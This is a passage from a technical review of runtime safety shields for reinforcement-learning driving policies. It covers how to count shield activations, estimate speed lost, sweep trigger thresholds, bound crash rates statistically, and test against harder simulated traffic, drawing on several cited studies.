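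A builder can check calibration in simulation by starting the policy and the backup from the same state many times and recording which does better. Among 200 scenes with a stated confidence between 85 and 90 per cent, the policy should do better in about 175. If it does better in only 130, the builder has to raise the threshold or correct the formula. The check covers only the kinds of traffic in the simulator, so the result may not hold on a different road.

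*Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses that change of surroundings for policies that turn sensor data directly into driving commands. It lists failures such as late braking in fog and sideways drift near intersections, and attributes them partly to control that ignores uncertainty. It proposes a single uncertainty signal that influences the policy's attention, reward, exploration and transfer to a new setting. This builds caution into the policy rather than adding it from outside, as a shield does. The signal still needs to be checked against results in the new setting.

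Until someone has done that check, it is safer to add a value comparison to the recoverability rule than to replace the rule with it. The shield then uses estimated values only to choose between the policy's action and IDM's when the rule allows both. If the rule's braking model is right, a wrong estimate only makes the drive slower or less comfortable. By contrast, the value estimate in the adaptive safeguard of 2020 can cancel an RSS intervention, so a wrong estimate can allow a crash.

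## Measuring how often the shield acts and what it costs in speed

A shield that brakes too readily can keep collisions rare, but the car then makes little progress. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, therefore recommend reporting a fallback frequency with every collision rate. Highway tests should also report the speed cost, which is the fall in average speed when the same policy drives the same traffic with the shield on instead of off.

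### Four ways to count

Researchers count a shield's actions in at least four ways:

- the share of control steps on which the shield changes the policy's command, even slightly
- the share of time during which the backup drives
- the number of activations per kilometre
- the number of emergency brakes, per kilometre or as a share of steps

A shield can score low on one measure and high on another. In an invented example, three shields each supervise a 10-kilometre drive at 25 m/s, with ten control steps a second. The drive takes 400 seconds, or 4,000 steps, and each shield changes the action in 120 of them, or 3 per cent. After every activation, the car regains its speed at 1 m/s².

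| What the shield does | Activations per km | Speed lost each time | Distance lost in all | Fall in average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 corrections of 0.1 s, braking at 1 m/s² | 12 | 0.1 m/s | 1.2 m | 0.01% |
| 12 takeovers of 1 s, braking at 2 m/s² | 1.2 | 2 m/s | 36 m | 0.4% |
| 4 takeovers of 3 s, braking at 4 m/s² | 0.4 | 12 m/s | 360 m | 3.5% |

The shield that activates the fewest times reduces speed the most. Counting emergency brakes would distinguish this shield from the other two, but would show no difference between those two.

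Converting one unit into another takes the car's average speed and the average length of an activation:

- activations per hour = activations per kilometre × average speed in km/h
- share of time = activations per hour × average length in seconds / 3,600

The adaptive safeguard that Cao and colleagues tested in 2020, for example, intervened 51 times per 1,000 kilometres at an average speed of 59.3 km/h, or about three times an hour. If we assume each intervention lasted 3 seconds, the safeguard was in control for 0.25 per cent of the time. The share would be 0.08 per cent with 1-second interventions and 0.84 per cent with 10-second ones.

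The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. In the one-lane Asmeta experiments, at one decision a second, the most cautious shield changed a smaller share of decisions than the plain RSS trigger. But the cautious shield almost stopped the car, so it changed about 180 decisions per kilometre, compared with 24 for the plain trigger.

### Two sets of rates from 2026

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, built a highway planner that learns how much a passenger cares about speed, smoothness and motion sickness. It learns only the weights on those three goals and uses conventional optimisation to plan. Every 0.25 seconds, a separate safety supervisor checks the next 1.5 seconds of the plan for collisions and road edges. If the plan fails, the supervisor tries a fixed set of steering and acceleration commands and picks the safe one that best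 preserves the car's speed and heading.

The supervisor overrode the planner on 1.621 per cent of steps during learning. Afterwards, the team tested nine final controllers, one for each combination of three simulated passengers and three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. Override rates for these controllers ranged from 0.625 to 4.271 per cent.

Those percentages come from little driving. Each final controller drove four one-minute episodes, or 960 steps, so the percentages represent between 6 and 41 changed steps. The controller with 41 averaged 19.8 m/s and covered about 4.8 kilometres, which gives 8.6 changed steps per kilometre. Its shield could have activated anywhere from 0.2 times per kilometre, if all 41 steps were consecutive, to 8.6 times, if none were. Small differences between the controllers also mean little. The same simulated passenger with medium susceptibility had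 a slightly faster car, at 20.1 m/s, but only 13 overrides.

The override rate doesn't count the planner's own fallback, which holds the speed and steers straight along the road when the optimiser finds no feasible plan. The car exceeded its limits on speed, heading or sideways acceleration on 106 steps, 90 during this fallback and 16 during supervisor overrides, so a log of only the overrides would miss most of these steps. The highest sideways acceleration was 11.7 m/s², and the limit was 2.2.

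The supervisor found no safe command on 34 steps during learning, or about one override in 260, and on those steps it chose the command that delayed the predicted collision or road departure longest. None of the full system's runs ended in a collision. Mo and colleagues did not run the planner with the supervisor off, so their results do not show how the supervisor affected speed.

*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates mild corrections from emergencies in cruise control. The study puts a filter behind twelve finished controllers, eleven learned and one IDM. The filter requires a gap of 3 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.5 seconds. Every 0.1 seconds, it predicts the next step for several possible combinations of vehicle mass, road slope and engine and brake response, and adds a margin based on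 recent prediction errors. It then makes the smallest change to the controller's command that satisfies the requirement. If it finds no such command, it brakes as hard as it can.

The filter corrected 6.63 per cent of steps and used the emergency brake on 0.95 per cent. The controllers collided in 904 of 2,400 episodes without the filter and in none with it. Averaged over all steps, the changes were only about 0.06 m/s² for a 1,500-kilogram car, so the filter altered the driving less than one might think from the 6.63 per cent.

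A higher correction rate did not mean better protection. Two other filters in the same test limited how fast the safety margin could shrink. The one that checked a single set of vehicle properties corrected 8.11 per cent of steps and kept the required gap throughout 74.4 per cent of episodes. The one that checked eight sets corrected 8.02 per cent of steps and kept the gap throughout 99.0 per cent of episodes.

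In a smaller test of 180 episodes, the filter used the emergency brake on 1,241 of 90,000 steps, or 1.4 per cent. On 808 of those steps, no command could satisfy the requirement. On the other 433, about a third of the total, the numerical solver failed, a software problem that a better solver might remove. The per-step rate makes emergency braking seem rarer than it would to a passenger, who would have felt it in 145 of the 180 episodes, or about four out of five 50-second drives.

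All of those drives included a leader that braked at 4 m/s² for at least two seconds. The rates would probably be lower on an ordinary road, where such hard braking is less common.

In this test, IDM without the filter kept the required gap from start to finish in only 93 of 200 episodes, about the same share as the best group of learned controllers. Some activations are therefore due more to a strict trigger than to a bad policy. Running the same trigger on the backup alone would show how many.

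### From activations to lost speed

An activation can slow the car in two ways. The backup may drive more slowly than the policy would have, and the car needs time to regain its speed after braking.

Consider a car at 28 m/s that loses 8 m/s by braking at 4 m/s² and then regains it at 1 m/s². Braking takes 2 seconds, during which the car falls 8 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. Regaining the speed takes 8 seconds and costs another 32 metres. The total of 40 metres follows from

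- distance lost = (speed drop² / 2) × (1/braking + 1/acceleration)

At 28 m/s, 40 metres is a delay of 1.4 seconds. The effect on average speed depends on how far the car travels between activations:

- fall in average speed = distance lost / (distance between activations + distance lost)

One such activation per kilometre lowers average speed by about 3.8 per cent, and one every 10 kilometres lowers it by 0.4 per cent. If the policy takes over again as soon as the braking ends, four-fifths of the loss occurs after that point. A log of the time under backup would miss this part of the loss because it would cover only the first 2 seconds.

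Accelerating harder after the hand-back reduces the lost distance more than braking harder before it. Regaining speed at 2 m/s² instead of 1 cuts the loss from 40 metres to 24, whereas braking at 2 m/s² instead of 4 raises it only to 48. If IDM also drives while the car speeds up, the loss is larger for the same maximum acceleration, because IDM accelerates less as the car nears its desired speed. With a desired speed of 33.3 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², the 32 metres lost while regaining speed become about 42, or 14 with highway-env's maximum of 3 m/s².

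The size of the speed drop matters most, because the formula squares it. The car loses 10 metres with a drop of 4 m/s, a quarter of what it loses with a drop of 8 m/s. So an earlier trigger that halves the drop saves time overall, as long as the shield acts less than four times as often.

The car can lose far more distance by driving slowly under the backup than by braking. It loses 8 metres for each second it drives at 20 m/s instead of 28, so a minimum of 3 seconds at the lower speed adds 24 metres to the 40 lost in braking. If it spends a minute behind a truck at 22 m/s when the policy would have overtaken at 28, it loses 360 metres, as much as in nine of the braking episodes. A backup that cannot change lanes, or a hand-back condition that the car cannot meet behind a truck, is therefore likely to slow the car more overall than a few episodes of sharp braking.

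This arithmetic cannot replace a run with the shield off. If the next lane had been full, the policy would also have stayed behind the truck, and the shield would not have slowed the car. The 40 metres can also disappear later, for example when the car reaches a queue it would have had to join anyway.

### The same policy with and without safety rules

Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, ran an early comparison of this kind. They trained a policy to drive on a three-lane highway in SUMO and then tested it with and without added safety rules, which were simpler than IDM and MOBIL. One rule sets a minimum time gap to the leader:

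- minimum time gap = 2 × closing speed / maximum braking

If the gap is shorter, the car brakes as hard as it can until it matches the leader's speed. Two other rules cancel a lane change if the new leader would be too close by the same formula, or if the new follower is faster than the ego vehicle.

Each figure in the table comes from 100 one-minute drives. The slower cars had a desired speed of 18 or 16 m/s, the faster cars 25 m/s, and the ego vehicle 21 m/s. "Imperfect" means that SUMO added random errors to the other drivers' behaviour.

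| Slower cars | Other drivers | Speed without rules | Speed with rules | Speed cost | Collisions without and with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | Perfect | 20.71 m/s | 20.62 m/s | 0.4% | 2% and 0% |
| 18 m/s | Imperfect | 20.09 m/s | 20.08 m/s | 0.05% | 3% and 0% |
| 16 m/s | Perfect | 20.04 m/s | 19.87 m/s | 0.8% | 2% and 0% |
| 16 m/s | Imperfect | 19.87 m/s | 19.81 m/s | 0.3% | 4% and 0% |

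The four rows together are convincing evidence of a safety gain, with 11 collisions in 400 drives without the rules and none in 400 with them. A difference of two collisions against none in a single row could easily be due to luck.

The reductions in speed are too small to distinguish from chance. When Makantasis and colleagues later added trucks, buses and motorcycles to the traffic, the average speed fell by 0.13 m/s, which they put down mainly to randomness in the generated traffic. Three of the four reductions in the table are smaller than that. By the arithmetic above, a difference of 0.09 m/s over one minute is 5.4 metres, or an average of one 40-metre slowdown every seven or eight drives.

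The test design also kept the measured loss of speed small. Traffic was light, at 600 vehicles per lane per hour, which at 20 m/s leaves about 120 metres from one car to the next. The car-following rule acts only when the ego vehicle is closing in, so it would let the car tailgate a leader at equal speed. The runs "without rules" still used a filter that removed lane changes leading to an immediate collision, so the comparison leaves out any speed lost to that filter.

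The Asmeta enforcer's plain RSS trigger reduced the distance travelled on a single lane by 8 or 1 per cent, depending on the decision frequency. Together, the two studies suggest that a moderate trigger reduces speed by between almost nothing and 8 per cent in simulated traffic. Neither study used IDM and MOBIL as the backup.

### Comparisons between different controllers

Makantasis and colleagues also compared their policy with SUMO's own rule-based driver. With the safety rules on, the policy was 2 to 12 per cent faster, depending on the traffic. That result helps someone choosing between the two drivers, but it doesn't measure how much the rules slow the policy. Most published speed figures for shielded policies have the same limitation.

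*Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, by Hegde and Bouroche, studies connected cars merging from an on-ramp. The shield keeps each car a set number of seconds behind the car ahead, plus a small buffer, by making the smallest sufficient change to its speed. It allows a lane change only if the gaps ahead and behind in the new lane are long enough. Hegde and Bouroche report no crashes and "comparable average speeds" in light and moderate traffic. However, they compared policies trained with the shield to policies trained without one, so the policies may differ. Every car also shares its position and speed without delay, so the shield doesn't have to predict what the others will do.

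Their result may not carry over to dense traffic. If every car keeps a fixed time gap, the highest speed the lane can sustain is

- speed = (distance from one front bumper to the next − car length) / time gap

When 5-metre cars are spaced 100 metres apart, front bumper to front bumper, a minimum gap of 1.5 seconds allows 63 m/s, which is well above normal driving speeds, so the rule doesn't slow traffic. At a spacing of 25 metres, the same rule limits speed to 13 m/s, about a third less than the 20 m/s that a 1-second gap would allow.

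In simulated city traffic, IDM drove faster on average than two learned policies when all three used the same shield. *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments* (Haritz, Wanke and Liebig, 2024) simulated junctions where buildings hide some of the crossing traffic. The shield assumes that a car is waiting behind each blocked view. It brakes at 7 m/s² when the controlled car is about to run out of room to stop before a point where someone else has priority. With the shield, IDM averaged 23.0 and the learned policies averaged 19.8 and 20.1. The published table omits the unit, but it must be km/h, since another driver in the test stopped accelerating at 50 km/h.

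The learned policies' training probably explains part of the gap. The reward penalized them whenever the shield had to slow the car, most heavily for emergency braking. A policy can avoid these penalties by approaching every junction slowly. The shield then acts less often, but the policy itself now drives slowly, so switching the shield off would not bring the speed back.

Haritz and colleagues conclude that one learned policy was safer than IDM, with a collision rate of 0.05 against 0.09. They describe this rate as collisions divided by average speed. Multiplying by average speed gives about one collision in 1,000 episodes for the learned policy and two for IDM, which is far too few to rank them.

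The result was the opposite on simulated highways, where De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, compared four types of learned policy with a driver based on IDM and MOBIL. Built-in safety limits restricted the speeds and lane changes that the learned policies could choose. All four did better than the IDM and MOBIL driver at every traffic density, from very calm to dense, and none caused a crash. De Cooman and Suykens describe their rule-based driver as conservative, so less conservative settings might have narrowed the gap. They plot the results as curves and don't give the speeds as numbers.

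These two studies differ on which driver is better, so time under an IDM-based backup does not always reduce speed. The backup may even drive faster than an overly cautious policy. Whether time under the backup raises or lowers speed depends on the policy and on the backup's settings.

The closest test of an IDM takeover is in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* by Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026). One of their baselines gives IDM control of the car whenever the policy's behaviour is unsafe. They trained this baseline separately from the plain policy, so comparing the two again involves two different policies. The table shows the share of episodes without a collision and, for the two ramp tasks, the share in which the car completed the manoeuvre.

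| Task | Plain policy, no collision | IDM takeover, no collision | Plain policy, completed | IDM takeover, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway | 8.6% | 89.1% | – | – |
| Merging from a ramp | 97.3% | 48.2% | 59.3% | 89.3% |
| Leaving by a ramp | 62.1% | 97.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

IDM greatly reduced collisions on the two-lane highway, but three methods that checked each action against a safe distance had none. In the merging test, the version with IDM collided far more often than the plain policy, perhaps partly because IDM reacts only to the car ahead in its own lane. In the highway-exit test, it avoided nearly all collisions but almost never took the exit. The plain policy never took it, so IDM is not the only cause. A car that drives past its exit at full speed would still have a high average speed. Krasowski and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their lane-change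 tests.

Yan and colleagues plot average speeds for several traffic densities, but they give neither the numerical values nor an activation rate for the IDM version.

| Study | What the comparison changes | Traffic | Speed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makantasis and colleagues | Safety rules on or off, same policy | Light highway traffic | 0.05 to 0.8% lower with rules | 11 in 400 drives without rules, none in 400 with them |
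| Hegde and Bouroche | Policies trained with or without a shield | On-ramp, light and moderate | "Comparable" | None with the shield |
| Haritz and colleagues | IDM or a learned policy, both shielded | City, 30 to 120 cars and as many pedestrians | IDM 23.0 km/h, learned 19.8 and 20.1 km/h | About 2 in 1,000 episodes for IDM, 1 or 2 for learned |
| De Cooman and Suykens | Learned policies with built-in limits, or IDM and MOBIL | Highway, very calm to dense | Curves only | None for learned |
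| Yan and colleagues | Separately trained policies, with or without IDM takeover | Two lanes, six densities | Curves only | In 10.9% of episodes with IDM, 91.4% without |

None of the studies cited here reports both an activation rate and a speed cost for an IDM and MOBIL backup under a learned policy. Walters and colleagues come closest because they recorded the share of cars in defensive mode and the speed of the traffic, but their backup replaced a driver that was not learned.

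A builder therefore has to estimate or measure the loss of speed. In the earlier example, a policy driving at 30 m/s meets a truck at 20 m/s every 2 kilometres, and the trigger fires each time. If the car brakes to the truck's speed at 4 m/s² and then accelerates back at 1 m/s², it loses 62.5 metres compared with holding 30 m/s, which lowers its average speed by 3 per cent. If the backup also follows each truck for 30 seconds before the policy can overtake, the loss grows to 362.5 metres, or 15 per cent, although the activation rate is still 0.5 per kilometre.

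### What distorts a speed comparison

Crashes cut episodes short, and the driving recorded before a crash may not be typical of the whole episode. A one-minute test might start with 20 seconds of open road at 30 m/s and continue with 40 seconds of dense traffic at 20 m/s, so that a complete run averages 23.3 m/s. If 40 per cent of the unshielded runs crash on entering the dense traffic, those runs average 30 m/s and raise the mean over all unshielded runs to 26 m/s. A shield that prevents the crashes without slowing the car would then appear to reduce average speed by about 10 per cent. If the test began with a standing start instead, early crashes would lower the unshielded average, and the shield would seem to make the car faster.

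The 40 per cent is realistic for a weak policy. In the cruise-control tests, 38 per cent of unfiltered episodes ended in a collision, and Zhou and colleagues warn that this confounds comparisons of driving quality between methods. Even a few crashes can matter when the measured difference in speed is tiny. In the 2019 highway tests, two crashed drives that were 5 m/s faster or slower than the rest would have shifted the average of 100 drives by 0.1 m/s, more than the 0.09 m/s difference in the first row of the table.

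Distance covered in a fixed time has the opposite problem. A crashed car stops covering ground, so every metre driven after a prevented crash counts in the shield's favour. This is fair in a measure of overall usefulness, but it hides how much the shield slows a car that would not have crashed. Comparing only the traffic scenes in which the car did not crash with or without the shield avoids this problem, but excludes the most dangerous scenes, where the shield is likely to act most. A builder can report both the average over all scenes and the comparison over the crash-free ones.

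Changes in traffic and crashes can both affect average speed. Yan and colleagues' method averaged 7.34 m/s in ordinary multi-lane traffic and 6.69 m/s when neighbouring cars sometimes forced their way into its lane. In the harder test, 13.4 per cent of runs ended in a collision, so the two averages do not cover equally long drives.

Speed limits can hide a difference between two drivers. If one would choose 35 m/s on a clear road and the other 30, both will drive at 25 under a limit of 25. In the tests by Yan and colleagues, the ego vehicle could not exceed 10 m/s and the surrounding cars started at 5 to 6 m/s, which left little room for the methods to differ in speed. The 2019 policy had a desired speed of 21 m/s and averaged 20.71 without the safety rules, so it had little room to go faster. A low limit also shortens braking distances and reduces the speed the car can lose, so a test under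 one understates how much the shield would slow the car at 30 m/s.

An average over all traffic can hide a large slowdown in dense traffic. Suppose a shield lowers speed by 0.2 per cent on 90 kilometres of light traffic at 28 m/s, and by 8 per cent on 10 kilometres of dense traffic at 14 m/s. The average speed for the whole trip falls by only 1.7 per cent, but a commuter who drives only the dense part would be slowed by 8 per cent.

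The opposite mistake is to blame the shield for slowing that the traffic causes. With the safety rules off, the 2019 policy held its desired speed for 73 per cent of the time when a new vehicle entered the road every 8 seconds, but only 56 per cent when one entered every second. A shielded run in the denser traffic would look slow beside an unshielded run in the lighter traffic even if the shield never acted. The comparison must therefore use runs at the same density, preferably with the same cars starting in the same places.

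## Testing the shield and setting its threshold

To find out what a shield contributes, a builder needs to test the policy alone, the backup alone, and the two together. All three tests should use the same scenes. In a simulator, a random seed fixes where the other cars start and how their drivers behave, so each version can start from the same thousand scenes. The traffic still diverges once the versions act differently, because the other cars react to them.

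The policy-alone drives give the crash rate that the shield has to lower and the speed it has to preserve. The backup-alone drives show whether the learned policy is worth keeping, since a backup that is both safer and faster could replace it. But these drives make the backup look better than it would under the shield, because it never has to take over when the policy has left a short gap. A useful fourth test therefore starts the backup from situations recorded at the moment of takeover.

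### Sweeping the threshold

The builder then repeats the combined drives at several trigger thresholds. In this invented example, the shield takes over when the gap falls below a multiple of the RSS distance, and the builder tests each setting over 10,000 kilometres.

| Setting | Collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 60 | 28.0 m/s |
| 0.5 × RSS distance | 31 | 27.9 m/s |
| 0.75 × RSS distance | 12 | 27.6 m/s |
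| 1 × RSS distance | 5 | 27.0 m/s |
| 1.25 × RSS distance | 7 | 26.2 m/s |
| 1.5 × RSS distance | 4 | 25.1 m/s |
| Backup alone | 9 | 24.6 m/s |

On a plot of collisions against average speed, each setting is one point. The builder can discard any setting that another beats on both measures. Here, the RSS distance itself beats both the 1.25 setting and the backup alone. (An earlier trigger can cause more collisions if the extra braking leads to rear-end crashes, although 5 and 7 are close enough for chance to explain the difference.)

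The remaining settings trade safety against speed, and choosing between them requires a collision limit as well as the plot. The builder should set this limit before seeing the results, because almost any setting can pass a limit chosen afterwards. If the limit is 10 collisions per 10,000 kilometres, the RSS distance is the fastest setting that meets it.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) uses a similar rule outside driving. It compares shields at risk limits of 1, 5 and 20 per cent and highlights the safe ones that leave the agent the most freedom to act. It also tests them on timid, greedy and random agents. A car's shield needs the same tests, and the sweep of thresholds has to be repeated for each new version of the policy, because a threshold that suits a timid policy may be too loose for a greedy one.

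### How much driving a claim needs

Crashes are rare, so a low count can be luck. If a car's true rate is r collisions per kilometre and collisions are independent, the chance of driving d kilometres without one is

- chance of no collisions = e^(−rd)

If collisions occur independently at an average rate of r per kilometre, the probability of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−rd), which is about 5 per cent when rd is 3. A car that completes 1,000 kilometres without a collision could still have a true rate as high as about 3 per 1,000 kilometres, at 95 per cent confidence. To show a rate below 1 per million kilometres at the same confidence, it would have to drive about 3 million kilometres without a collision, which takes 30,000 hours at 100 km/h.

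Every collision during the test raises the upper limit:

| Collisions in the test | 95% upper limit for the same distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 17.0 |

The setting chosen above had 5 collisions in 10,000 kilometres, so its true rate could be as high as 10.5 per 10,000, just over the limit of 10. The slower 1.5 setting, with 4 collisions, passes. The builder should test over a longer distance before giving up almost 2 m/s for one fewer collision. If the faster setting has 10 collisions in 20,000 kilometres, its true rate could be only as high as 8.5 per 10,000, and it passes too.

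The extra driving should use new scenes, because choosing the best of many settings favours those that were lucky. Suppose ten settings all have a true rate of 3 collisions per 1,000 kilometres, and each is tested for 1,000 kilometres in different traffic. The chance that at least one setting has no collisions is 40 per cent.

These limits apply only to traffic like that in the test. If the other drivers never brake hard during the test, even a million kilometres of driving provides little evidence about what happens when one does.

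### Traffic that follows the backup's own equations

In many highway tests, the surrounding cars also follow IDM and MOBIL, so they behave as the backup driver's equations assume. MOBIL's safety test uses IDM to predict how hard the new follower will brake, and the prediction is exactly right if that car runs IDM with the same settings. A human driver may brake later or less hard than IDM predicts.

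MOBIL traffic also leaves out the hardest cut-ins. In the mild cut-in that Kesting and colleagues simulated in 2009, IDM braked at 8 m/s². A MOBIL driver with a braking limit of 4 m/s² would have rejected that lane change as unsafe, so the backup would never encounter it, however long the test.

Results from nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded city driving, give a rough idea of the size of the effect. It scores planners from 0 to 100 on progress, avoiding at-fault collisions, and staying on the road. The other cars can replay their recorded movements or react, and *nuPlan-R* (2025) notes that reactive cars in such benchmarks typically use IDM. In results listed by *MDG* (2025), switching from replayed to reactive traffic raised the IDM planner's score from 75.6 to 77.3 on one set of scenes and from 70.4 to 74.4 on another. The score of Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, fell from 89.9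 to 82.8 and from 89.2 to 82.9.

Familiar traffic is only one possible explanation for IDM's gain. *CaRL* (2025) points out that replayed cars can drive into a stationary vehicle, which penalises a cautious planner. Learned planners also do not always lose many points in reactive traffic. The best version of CaRL's planner, trained by reinforcement learning, scored 93.1 there and 93.9 in replayed traffic.

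### What a theorem prover found in highway-env

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied the ABZ 2025 highway problem, which the TTC shield and the Asmeta enforcer also addressed. They used KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about systems that combine software with physical motion. They proved that a car on a single lane never hits the car ahead, for a trip of any length, if it brakes whenever its chosen acceleration would leave too little room to stop. The proof holds even if the car's reaction time and braking strength vary within limits and the car ahead brakes as hard as it can at any moment.

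When they applied the result to highway-env, the simulator did not match the written specification:

- In the specification, "slower" always brakes. In the simulator it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 speeds up to 15.
- The specification lets the leader brake hard at any time. The simulator's leaders run IDM and rarely do.
- The specification allows for weaker brakes on the ego vehicle. The simulator always gives it full braking power.
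- The simulator seems to start its cars from only a small part of the situations that the specification permits.

Prebet and colleagues corrected the actions and trained a new network. They tested it alone and with two kinds of shield, one that replaces an unsafe action with braking and one that picks the network's highest-ranked safe action. Each result comes from 1,000 simulations that began with enough room to avoid a crash. Prebet and colleagues reported these crash rates and average rewards:

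| Leader | Network alone | Shield that brakes | Shield that picks a safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows IDM | 0%, reward 17.63 | 0%, reward 16.72 | 0%, reward 17.63 |
| Brakes hard | 99.6%, reward 5.44 | 0%, reward 16.47 | 0%, reward 16.47 |

When the lead vehicle followed IDM, the shields appeared useless, and the braking shield reduced the reward by 5 per cent. When the lead vehicle braked, the same network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without a shield. A builder who tested only in the simulator's default traffic would have concluded that the network needed no shield.

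Even in the default traffic, the clean record from 1,000 random runs was misleading. A verification program searched for inputs that led the network to make unsafe choices, and simulations started from those inputs produced 538 crashes behind an IDM leader. Braking would have prevented every one. The random runs missed these crashes because they started from other inputs.

The team then trained a smaller network among cars that had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop at each control step. This network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking leader, yet the search found 8,713 crashes with braking leaders and 4,852 with IDM leaders. More varied training helped, but random testing still missed many failures.

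In 221 of those cases, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which the proof had ruled out. The simulator's arithmetic caused these crashes. A simulator that moves a car through each time step at the speed it had when the step began overstates the stopping distance from 30 m/s by 1.5 metres at 10 steps a second, and by 0.15 metres at 100. Anyone who finds a crash that the shield should have prevented can rerun the simulation with shorter steps before changing the shield.

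### Tests with other kinds of traffic

Recorded traffic contains real cut-ins and hesitation, but the recorded cars cannot react to the ego vehicle. Krasowski and colleagues counted only the crashes that the ego vehicle causes. This avoids blaming it when a replayed car hits it from behind, but can also hide the danger of needless braking.

Other driver models do react. *nuPlan-R* replaces the IDM cars with ones controlled by a network trained on recorded traffic, and finds them more realistic and more varied. A simpler option is to keep IDM but give the drivers slower reactions, shorter time gaps and occasional emergency stops. In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made the car in front stop suddenly, wait three seconds and drive on. Two learned drivers from earlier research crashed in 24.8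 and 24.1 per cent of these tests, compared with 1.4 and 2.7 per cent of ordinary ones.

An adversarial test uses another driver trained to create dangerous situations. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, rewarded a lead car for minimising the time headway of the car behind. A car in the next lane can likewise be rewarded for cutting in close. The attacker needs limits on its braking and steering, because no shield can prevent a crash when another car swerves into the side of the shielded car. Adversarial tests find weaknesses quickly, but their crash rates do not predict crash rates on real roads, where few drivers try to cause a crash.

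Sensor noise affects the trigger as well as the backup. Suppose the trigger fires below 72 metres, the true gap is a steady 75, and each measurement has a typical error of 2 metres. One reading in 15 will fall below the threshold. At ten independent readings a second, the shield has a 50 per cent chance of activating within any given second, although nothing is wrong. Averaging several readings reduces these false alarms but delays the shield's response to real danger. If the policy and the shield share sensors on the real car, the test should give both the same errors. Otherwise the shield will appear to catch mistakes that it would also make on the real car.

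### A threshold that adapts to traffic

A threshold chosen in light traffic may be wrong an hour later. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a shield that adjusts its own. It starts each drive with a budget of risk, measured by how close the car comes to others, and spreads what is left over the remaining steps:

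- risk allowed now = (budget left / steps left) × traffic factor

The traffic factor is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or changes suddenly. If the risk of the policy's action exceeds the allowed level, the shield substitutes a safer action.

With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the shield at first allows 0.1 per step. If the car has used 8 by the halfway point, the allowance falls to 0.04. But if it has used nothing after 90 steps, the allowance rises to 1, ten times the starting value, unless the traffic factor offsets it. The shield therefore becomes more permissive towards the end of a quiet drive, which is hard to justify on a road. Calculating the allowance also requires knowing when the drive will end.

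Tomashevskiy tested the same learned policy with and without the shield on four highway-env tasks, each with four levels of change in traffic density and behaviour. The shield cut the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. On the highway task, the unshielded rate rose from 5 per cent in steady traffic to 10 per cent in the most changeable traffic, while the shielded rate rose from 0.2 to 0.95 per cent. The shield therefore still prevented about nine-tenths of collisions in the most changeable traffic, although the shielded rate was almost five times as high as in steady traffic.

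These results do not show that adapting the threshold helps, because the study did not test the same shield with a fixed threshold. It also reports neither speed nor activation rate, so a builder cannot place the shield on the plot described above. The detailed tables seem to contain errors; for the merging task, some of the minimum distances repeat the digits of the collision rates (19.92 and 0.1992, for example), and the two measures have identical standard deviations. The large drop in collisions is plausible, but the exact figures need checking.

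### Training with the shield on

A builder can add the shield to a finished policy or train the policy with it. Adding the shield afterwards is simpler, and in the 2020 lane-change tests by Krasowski and colleagues it worked as well as training with the shield. But a policy trained alone has had no training with its actions overridden, and Jin and colleagues note that a shield added at deployment can force the agent into safe but poor behaviour.

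Training under the shield lets the policy learn what triggers it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that this made learning faster, eliminated violations during training, and reduced rapid back-and-forth corrections afterwards. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested a filter that simulates a backup manoeuvre on two other control tasks, with five random seeds each, and also found no violations during training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a competitive game with the same filter they will use in play, so that they learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. For a car, the equivalent would be to pull out early to overtake a truck instead of closing in on it until the shield brakes.

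Fang and colleagues put MOBIL inside the learning process instead. MOBIL calculates a probability for each lane choice and assigns zero to any lane that fails its safety test. The policy receives a compressed version of these probabilities, combined with a prediction of what a human driver would do. The policy can still choose a lane that MOBIL rejects, so MOBIL guides the choice without acting as a shield.

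| Driver | Average speed | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| IDM and MOBIL | 146.6 km/h | 0% |
| Learned policy alone | 152.5 km/h | 3.4% |
| With lane-change advice | 157.3 km/h | 2.6% |
| With advice and predicted movements of cars ahead | 159.4 km/h | 0.1% |

Most of the safety gain came from predicting the cars ahead. If each driver had 1,000 test drives, as in the emergency-stop test, the advice alone reduced crashes from 34 to 26, which could be chance, and the difference between 0 and 0.1 per cent would be a single crash. The drives lasted only about ten seconds each on a 420-metre road, and the surrounding cars followed IDM and MOBIL with settings fitted to German motorway data. The paper lists a desired speed of 130 km/h for IDM, but the rule-based driver's measured average was well above that, so it may have used other settings.

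### Switching the shield off

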